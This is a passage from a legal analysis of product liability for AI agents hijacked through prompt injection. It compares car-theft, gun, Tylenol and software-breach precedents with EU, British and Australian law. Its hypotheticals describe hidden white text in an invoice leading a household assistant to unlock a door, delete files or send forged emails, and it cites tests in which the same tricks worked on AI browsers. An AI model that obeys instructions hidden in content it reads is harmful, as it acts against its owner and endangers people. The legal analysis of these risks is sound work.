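- In September 2026, an appeals court revived the insurers' claims against the Korean parent companies. Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*, explains that this decision concerned jurisdiction, so it did not settle duty or causation.
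- A $145 million class settlement survived an appeal in January 2026. Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, reports that two objectors thought it gave too little to owners whose cars had never been stolen.
- The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) announced a settlement between the companies and 35 attorneys general, with a hardware fix that could cost more than $500 million.
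- Kansas City, one of the 17 local governments, has also settled, and will put the money towards preventing violence, according to Brooks (2026), in *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*.

Settlements create no precedent, and companies settle for many reasons. But settlements show that a manufacturer can pay heavily for a design that criminals exploit, even if no court decides that the design was defective.

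### Guns and poisoned capsules

Gun manufacturers have defended themselves more successfully. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that the manufacturers should have taken more care over marketing and distribution. Nobody claimed that the guns were defective, and New York's highest court remarked that the problem, if anything, was that "they work too well." The court found that the manufacturers had no such duty, because the possible plaintiffs were too numerous and each gun had passed through too many hands between the factory and the shooting.

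The same year, the California Supreme Court decided *Merrill v. Navegar*. In 1993, a gunman had killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office building, using two of Navegar's TEC-DC9 semi-automatic pistols among his weapons. Survivors and victims' relatives argued that Navegar had been negligent in selling the public a weapon so well suited to mass killing. A California statute barred courts from treating a gun as defective on the ground that its dangers outweighed its benefits. The court held that the plaintiffs' negligence claim relied on this barred argument, and ruled for Navegar.

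*Merrill* therefore gives the seller of an AI agent little support. The decision rested on a California gun statute, repealed in 2002, rather than a general rule that a crime relieves a manufacturer of liability. In 2005 Congress enacted something close to such a rule, but only for guns. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act allows some design defect claims but treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the "sole proximate cause" of the resulting harm. Gun manufacturers needed a statute to get that protection, and no similar statute protects sellers of AI agents.

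Guns also differ from agents because a design that prevented all injury would defeat a gun's purpose, whereas an assistant that ignores a burglar's commands does its job better. The closer comparison is with a gun that only its owner can fire. In *Cincinnati v. Beretta* (2002), Ohio's highest court let a city pursue a claim that manufacturers had left out feasible devices to prevent unauthorised use. The *Moshi* majority relied on that decision, but Murphy objected that Ohio's legislature had since almost entirely overruled it.

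*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) is a better precedent for the seller. Diane Elsroth died after taking a Tylenol capsule that somebody had filled with cyanide. The manufacturer knew of the danger because a poisoner had killed seven people in the Chicago area the same way in 1982. It had since given the package three tamper-resistant features, more than federal rules required. A federal court in New York ruled for the defendants without a trial, accepting that no package can defeat every determined tamperer.

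A doctored invoice is a little like a doctored capsule, because in both cases a stranger has tampered with something the user has to trust. If the assistant's seller had ranked instructions by source, filtered incoming text and denied the assistant access to the lock during email tasks, and an attacker still got in, the seller could argue, as the makers of Tylenol did, that its design was reasonable. It would win on that ground, without having to prove that the crime was a superseding cause.

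### Hackable cars and breached software

A person who sues in federal court before any criminal has exploited the weakness may lack standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2015), car owners alleged that hackers could take control of vehicles made by Toyota, Ford and General Motors. Nobody had hacked the plaintiffs' cars, and the known attacks had taken place under controlled conditions. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because the danger was too speculative and the owners' claim that they had paid too much did not alone establish an injury. An appeals court affirmed in 2017.

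In 2015, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while a *Wired* journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued for the amount they said they had overpaid for their vehicles. In *Flynn v. FCA* (2022), the Seventh Circuit held that they lacked standing. Once the defendants disputed the injury with evidence, the owners had to produce their own evidence that they had overpaid, but did not.

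These cases would defeat claims by most people who bought a vulnerable agent that nobody has hijacked. Zenity's demonstration would do little to help a Comet user sue if no attacker had ever accessed her files. But neither court decided that a hackable car is well designed, or that a hacker's crime relieves the manufacturer of liability. The family in version B or C has suffered an actual injury, so it would have standing.

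In May 2023, a criminal group called Clop used a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, affecting tens of millions of people. Many of those people sued Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, and organisations that had used it. In December 2024, Judge Allison Burroughs of the federal court in Massachusetts held that most of the plaintiffs she was considering had standing, because criminals had deliberately taken the data and had already misused some of it. In July 2025, she let negligence claims against Progress go forward and dismissed some other claims.

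The MOVEit flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that a database then runs as a command. Prompt injection is named after this older attack. Programmers have long been able to prevent SQL injection reliably by sending the database its commands and its data separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so Progress had less excuse for its flaw than an agent's seller has for a model that is sometimes fooled. But the seller's excuse is weaker if its own software decides what the model can do, because that software can also keep commands and data separate.

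### From stolen cars to the household assistant

The owner would like a jury to see her assistant's seller as another Kia. The two cases line up as follows:

| | Kia and Hyundai, as alleged | The household assistant's seller |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | A federal standard had linked theft to crashes since 1968 | Developers have published successful attacks on their own agents |
| Cheap safeguard | Immobilizer, about $170 a car | Approval step, or no access to the lock during email tasks |
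| What competitors did | 96% of other manufacturers' cars had an immobilizer by 2015 | No comparable figure |
| Skill needed | Little, with household tools | Little for a crude attack, much more against a well-defended agent |
| Evidence of real crimes | Police statistics from many cities | Mostly tests and demonstrations |

Knowledge is the easiest point for her to prove. The *Moshi* majority had to infer from an old regulation what carmakers knew, whereas AI developers have publicly admitted that their agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. Timing also favours her. The court ignored the Kia Challenge because it came after the cars were made, but the attack was well known before anyone sold a household assistant in 2026.

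An approval step for the front door may be even cheaper than an immobilizer, because it costs the seller almost nothing per copy. At $170 each, immobilizers for the 14.3 million cars in the insurers' case would have cost about $2.4 billion. If a typical theft causes $10,000 of harm (an invented figure), an immobilizer that stopped every theft would be worth its price if thieves would otherwise steal at least one car in 59.

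But no defence inside the model works as completely as an immobilizer, which keeps a car from starting without the right key. Training or a filter only makes a successful injection less likely. The owner can come closer by proposing a limit on the assistant's authority, such as denying it access to the lock during email tasks. Even an immobilizer does not stop a thief who tows the car or steals the key, and the *Moshi* majority did not require perfection.

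She has most trouble showing that the seller was an outlier. When 96% of other cars have a device, a jury can easily infer that it is practical and that leaving it out was a choice. Nobody has counted how many household assistants require approval before unlocking a door. The same trick worked on all six of the AI browsers and extensions that LayerX tested, so a claim that one seller's model was unusually vulnerable could fail for lack of a better model to compare it with. Her lawyer should instead look for inconsistency among the seller's own products. Santiago notes that Kia and Hyundai made immobilizers standard on the same models in Canada. A seller that gives its business customers an approval step but leaves it out of the household version has done something similar.

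There is also less evidence of real crimes. Kia could see that its cars were being stolen in Milwaukee, but an agent's seller may know only of attacks that researchers have carried out in tests. This makes the risk in the Hand formula harder to estimate, but it does not make the crime unforeseeable, since a company whose own staff have demonstrated the danger can recognise it before anyone is harmed.

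A missing immobilizer, as in *Moshi*, lets a thief take the car, but the thief does the driving. The hijacked assistant carries out the harmful act itself, using powers the seller gave it, and this difference helps the owner a good deal. Murphy called the lack of an immobilizer a mere condition that the thief exploited. That description is a much poorer fit for an assistant that sends the unlock command.

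### How much a seller must foresee

Some scholars doubt that the usual foreseeability test works when a machine chooses its own actions. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer describes a program that learned to predict how breast cancer would develop. It found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide than the cancer cells, which surprised the experts. Scherer warns that if AI systems can reach results their designers could not have expected, courts might treat what a system learned after its release as a superseding cause, which would leave its victims with nobody to sue.

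The worry is reasonable for an agent that does something bizarre without prompting. It applies less to an injection, where the sequence of events is well documented. Somebody hides a command, the agent reads it, and the agent uses one of its tools. California has also barred defendants from blaming the harm on an AI's autonomy.

The outcome often depends on how broadly a court describes the event the seller had to foresee. A seller could never foresee that white text in a plumber's bill would open a particular family's door, but could always foresee that someone might misuse the product. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, as the Sixth Circuit did when it considered crashes by thieves and ignored the details of the craze.

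On that approach, a seller that connects an agent to a front-door lock should foresee a break-in, and one that connects it to a file store should foresee deleted files. Suppose an attacker makes the agent email the factory where its owner works, reporting a gas leak in her name. The factory is evacuated, and a driver crashes in the rush to leave. A jury could believe that the seller should have expected forged emails and still think the crash too remote for the seller to be liable.

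Murphy's getaway car raises the same problem, and the word "foreseeable" is too flexible to solve it. Ohio courts also ask whether the harm followed directly from the defect, which depends on the number of steps between them. Neither side in *Moshi* argued about directness, but it would be a natural limit in cases about agents. An agent with many tools can start a long chain of events, and section 449 does not make its seller liable for every crime that results.

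### Why the attacker rarely pays

In principle, the family should recover its losses from the person who planted the text. But he may be abroad and using a stolen email account, and the assistant may not have recorded which message contained the text. Even if the family finds him, the law on computer crime was not written with prompt injection in mind.

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The person who sent the invoice never logged in to anything, and the assistant that opened the door was authorised to use the lock. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly and held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. A prosecutor could argue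 that the attacker gained access without permission by using the assistant as his instrument, but a defendant would have grounds to dispute this.

Another part of the Act fits better. It covers anyone who knowingly sends information or a command and by doing so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes making data unavailable, so deleting the photographs in version B should qualify. Version A is closer to ordinary wire fraud, which a prosecutor can charge but which gives the family no right to sue.

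The Act lets some victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year or someone was physically injured. A family that lost $400 would not qualify on its own. The same provision bars suits under the Act over negligently designed software, so the owner can't use the Act to sue the seller. She can still bring a product liability claim under state law.

An attacker who never appears in court can still reduce what the plaintiff receives, because many states let a jury assign part of the fault to someone who is absent. Suppose the jury values her injury in version C at $500,000 and assigns 80% of the fault to the attacker and the intruder and 20% to the seller. Under the Restatement volume on apportionment, the seller would owe the full $500,000, because a defendant that fails to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional harm must also cover the wrongdoer's share. In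 a state that makes each defendant pay only its own share, the seller would owe her $100,000, and the other $400,000 would be owed by the attacker and the intruder, whom the police may never find.

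## The European, British and Australian standard

If the owner of the household assistant lived in France, Britain or Australia, a court would ask whether the assistant was as safe as people are entitled to expect. That phrase comes from a European directive of 1985, which Britain put into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 and Australia largely followed. The European Union has since rewritten its own rules with software in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies first supply there after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

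The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, the owner can't sue the seller under the Directive itself, because a directive binds only governments. Her national court would still have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

### What people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The American consumer-expectations test depends on what ordinary users do expect, so a seller can benefit when the public learns that its product is dangerous. A European judge decides what the public at large is entitled to expect, which may be more safety than people actually expect.

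Warnings also protect the seller less. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", according to the opening explanatory paragraphs (recitals) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

The owner doesn't have to prove a reasonable alternative design, which the American risk-utility test would require. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, such as a front-door lock. A rival assistant that asks before opening doors would be useful evidence, but under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make this one defective.

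Recital 32 comes closer to covering prompt injection than anything in the American Restatements. Under it, a product can be defective "on account of its cybersecurity vulnerability", for example if it fails to meet security requirements that affect safety. Manufacturers who design a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour are also responsible if that behaviour causes harm. But not every vulnerability is a defect, and a judge would still have to decide how well an agent should resist attack.

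English judges applying the 1985 standard have disagreed about whether it matters that the manufacturer could not have made the product safer. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find it in a particular bag. The High Court held that the public was entitled to clean blood, and that whether anyone could have avoided the infection was irrelevant. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a steel part of an artificial hip broke three years after surgery. Another High Court judge rejected the claim and accepted that a product's benefits, and whether a safer design was practicable, could be relevant.

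Under the reasoning in the blood case, proving that no language model is immune to prompt injection would not help an agent's seller. Under the hip case, the seller could put much of the American risk-utility evidence before the judge, but the owner would still not have to present a safer design.

### Software and its manufacturer

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University mentions an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. The new Directive lists software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software runs on the owner's phone or is supplied through a cloud subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

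Information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the 1985 directive for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A seller whose assistant merely repeated a false account number to its owner could try to use that ruling, but the ruling would help much less if the assistant had made the payment.

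ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, even if it built the agent on someone else's model. The model's developer can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. Ford similarly blamed the company that turned its chassis into a garbage truck.

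The seller's liability is less clear if the family connected the lock themselves. Under recital 18, a seller doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, so the seller would not automatically be responsible for the lock as a component. But if the seller could foresee that families would connect their locks, the court can consider that when judging the assistant's own safety.

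### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, if the owner presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence it holds. That might include records of how often strangers plant instructions in its customers' messages. The seller may also have to compile documents for the purpose. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. This rule mostly brings European claimants closer to American ones, who can already demand documents from the other side.

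The owner must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But under Article 10 the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The seller fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The owner would say that a door opening because of a plumber's bill is just as obvious. However, the recital is meant for cases in which nobody could dispute the defect, and the seller will argue that its software ran as designed.

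Article 10 also helps a claimant whose case is excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, because it is technically complex. She only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and does not require her to explain how the AI system works. The insurer Zurich writes in *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026) that a court may presume a defect if the defendant can't explain its system. That overstates the rule, because the claimant must still show that a defect is likely.

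The owner could lose this presumption if her expert can feed the invoice to a copy of the assistant and show the door unlocking, because proof would then not be excessively difficult. She would need the presumption most if the seller had deleted the version she used, since a court can't order a company to disclose evidence it no longer has. The seller may rebut any of these presumptions.

### A known weakness without a complete fix

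A manufacturer has a defence under Article 11 if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". This is narrower than the American state-of-the-art defence, which can protect a seller when a safer design was not feasible. The European defence is unavailable if the defect could have been discovered, even if nobody could have fixed it. The court in the blood case rejected the 1985 version of this defence because the risk was known. AI developers have publicly described prompt injection for years, so they would have trouble claiming that nobody could have discovered it.

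A seller might argue that nobody could have discovered a particular trick, such as the web page that made browser agents act as if they were playing a game. The owner would answer that the defect is that the agent follows instructions from strangers, however they are worded. A court could accept the seller's narrower description of the defect if the trick was new, but hiding instructions in white text on an invoice is not a new trick.

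Under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was when the manufacturer released it. Under the new Directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still update it. If an update, or the lack of a necessary one, causes a defect, the manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. The law firm Reed Smith warns that a manufacturer that fails to patch a weakness could face strict liability if an attacker exploits it and somebody is injured.

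Perplexity took about four months to fix a flaw that could make Comet leak local files. If a new household assistant had a similar flaw in 2027, a person injured in the third month without a fix could base her claim on the missing patch, even if nobody knew about the attack when she subscribed.

An update may also bring an older assistant under the new rules. Suppose a company launched a calendar assistant in 2026 and gave it control of door locks in 2027. Under recital 40, software counts as newly supplied on the date an update substantially modifies it. Adding lock control could be a substantial modification if it created a new hazard that the company had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

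### Attackers and careless users

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. This leaves the seller of the hijacked assistant little room to blame the person who wrote the hidden text, the argument that divided the judges in *Moshi v. Kia*. A seller that owes $500,000 for the injury in version C must pay all of it, but can try to recover some from the attacker if the attacker is found.

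The owner must still prove that the defect caused her injury, but a court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. An intruder coming through an unlocked door is a fairly typical result, but a car crash after a false report of a gas leak prompts an evacuation is not.

Her own fault can reduce the award or defeat the claim, for example if she didn't read a clear request to unlock the door before approving it. An injured guest would not normally lose anything because of the host's carelessness, since a guest is not responsible for the host. The contract can't limit either person's rights under the Directive.

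### What the family could recover

The Directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can also claim for resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income.

Version C fits the Directive easily because somebody was hurt. If the intruder had only stolen a television, the family would have a weak claim, since the Directive refers to "damage to, or destruction of" property, and a stolen television may be undamaged.

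In version B, the family no longer has to argue that a photograph stored as data is property. It can claim the cost of recovering the files, though it may have suffered no financial loss if a free backup exists. Compensation for the photographs' sentimental value depends on national law. The seller's argument that the product damaged only itself is also weaker, because that exclusion applies to property and the Directive does not repeat it for data.

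The Directive excludes data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. If the owner sells pottery and the agent deletes photographs that she keeps both for her shop and for herself, she has no claim under it. Mixed use does not exclude physical property, such as a laptop. The developer whose coding agent erased his work files would lose for the same reason as the potter. A person whose files the agent leaked but did not damage would have to rely on data protection law.

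Version A fails under the Directive because the stolen $400 is pure economic loss, which Recital 24 treats as insufficient by itself. American product liability law usually excludes such losses too. The bank may not refund the money either. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses.

The family could still sue under national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate AI liability rules.

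### The Cyber Resilience Act

The public is entitled to the safety that the law requires, so a seller's duties under other EU laws can help the owner prove a defect. The most relevant of these laws is the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital elements. Its definition of these products, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes software and its remote data processing, so it should cover an assistant with an app on the owner's phone and a model on the seller's servers.

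Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products already in use. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026). One requirement is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment.

Read literally, that requirement would stop anyone from selling an AI assistant that reads email, because prompt injection is a known and exploitable vulnerability. The reference to risk assessment suggests a more workable reading, under which a seller complies if it has limited what a successful injection can do. In July 2026 the Commission issued guidance, not yet formally adopted, on when manufacturers may delay a fix. Under the guidance, they may weigh the danger against a genuine reason for a short delay, but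 cost, commercial strategy and their own willingness to accept risk do not justify leaving a known vulnerability unfixed.

From December 2027, a seller that connects an assistant to a lock without any such limit may have broken a mandatory safety requirement, and the owner could ask the court to presume a defect. Before then, she can argue only that the coming rules show what buyers may reasonably demand. *Recital 31* of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, confirms that a manufacturer could be liable for a lack of security updates after a product's release.

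### Britain

The British test is whether a product's safety is "such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The owner's main difficulty is that the 1987 Act covers physical products, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. An assistant sold inside a smart speaker has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but the same assistant downloaded to a phone probably doesn't. The law also judges a defect as of the time of supply, so an owner would find it harder to rely on a missing update than in the EU.

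The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes extending the Act to software and AI systems however the customer receives them, compensating people for destroyed data, and creating a presumption of defect for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

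Until then, the owner would probably sue in contract or negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises a legal statement in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects these to be the main routes for claims over harm caused by AI. For version B, she might also use section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader to repair or pay for damage that its digital content does to a consumer's device or other digital content, if reasonable care would have prevented it. The seller could reply that it supplied a service rather than digital content.

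The UK government may go further than the Law Commission. In its October budget, it promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit" (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and the government has not said whether it wants to let victims sue or to impose new duties on software companies.

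### Australia

The Australian Consumer Law has defined software as goods since 2010, and courts have applied the definition whatever form the software takes (Nguyen, 2026, *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Nguyen argues that AI systems are goods too, because they still consist of algorithms and code, even though developers build them from data instead of writing every rule. Some scholars prefer to call AI a service because its results vary, as a professional's work does.

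Goods have a safety defect if they are not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect. Nguyen considers this test the most important part of the law to rebuild, because it does not capture what is distinctive about defects in AI. AI systems are autonomous, complex and dependent on continual updates, and some make decisions that are hard to predict or control. Duffourc has a similar concern. The abstract on Legal Theory Blog describes AI products as showing "behavior" rather than the static conditions of traditional products, but only people and organisations can be held to standards of behaviour.

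Nguyen is right about updates, because the Australian test applies as of the time the manufacturer supplied the goods. That suits a ladder better than an assistant whose software changes every month. The argument about unpredictable behaviour matters less for version C. A judge can decide whether people are entitled to expect the front door to stay locked when the assistant reads a bill containing hidden text, even though nobody could predict every answer the model will give.

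Nguyen also wants the law to treat AI-related services as components, define the manufacturers of AI systems more clearly, and compensate more kinds of damage. The product liability rules cover injuries and damage to household goods, so they may not cover the deleted photographs. Separate consumer guarantees may help the family more. They require goods to be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe, and allow a buyer to claim for reasonably foreseeable losses. A buyer who lost money in version A could therefore have a claim under the guarantees that she would not have under the product liability rules.

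The table compares the product liability rules alone, leaving out contract, negligence and consumer guarantees.

| Loss | EU, new Directive | Britain, 1987 Act | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, stolen money | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Version B, family photographs | Covered | Probably not covered | Doubtful |
| Version C, bodily injury | Covered | Covered if the assistant counts as a product | Covered |
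| Files used for work | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

### The same agent in Texas and in Europe

An agent could be defective in the European Union but not in Texas, where a claimant must prove a safer alternative design. Weak evidence could easily lead to this difference. If the owner's expert had not tested the proposed design, a Texas judge might end the case, but a European judge could still find that people are entitled to an assistant that doesn't open the door for a stranger.

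If the seller had already used every feasible protection and an attack still succeeded, the two systems would differ even with perfect evidence. In Texas the owner would have no alternative to propose, so her design claim would fail. In Europe she could rely on the reasoning in the blood case, and the seller could rely on the hip case. The new Directive does not make clear which reasoning applies, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

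That difference is unlikely to matter for Version C, because the seller could have blocked the assistant's access to the lock while it handled email. The owner could probably prove that alternative design in Texas, and she would be wise to present it in Europe too.

An American court could allow claims for some losses that the European Directive does not cover. A self-employed designer whose agent deletes her clients' files has no claim under the Directive, but an American court that treats data as property might let her sue the seller.
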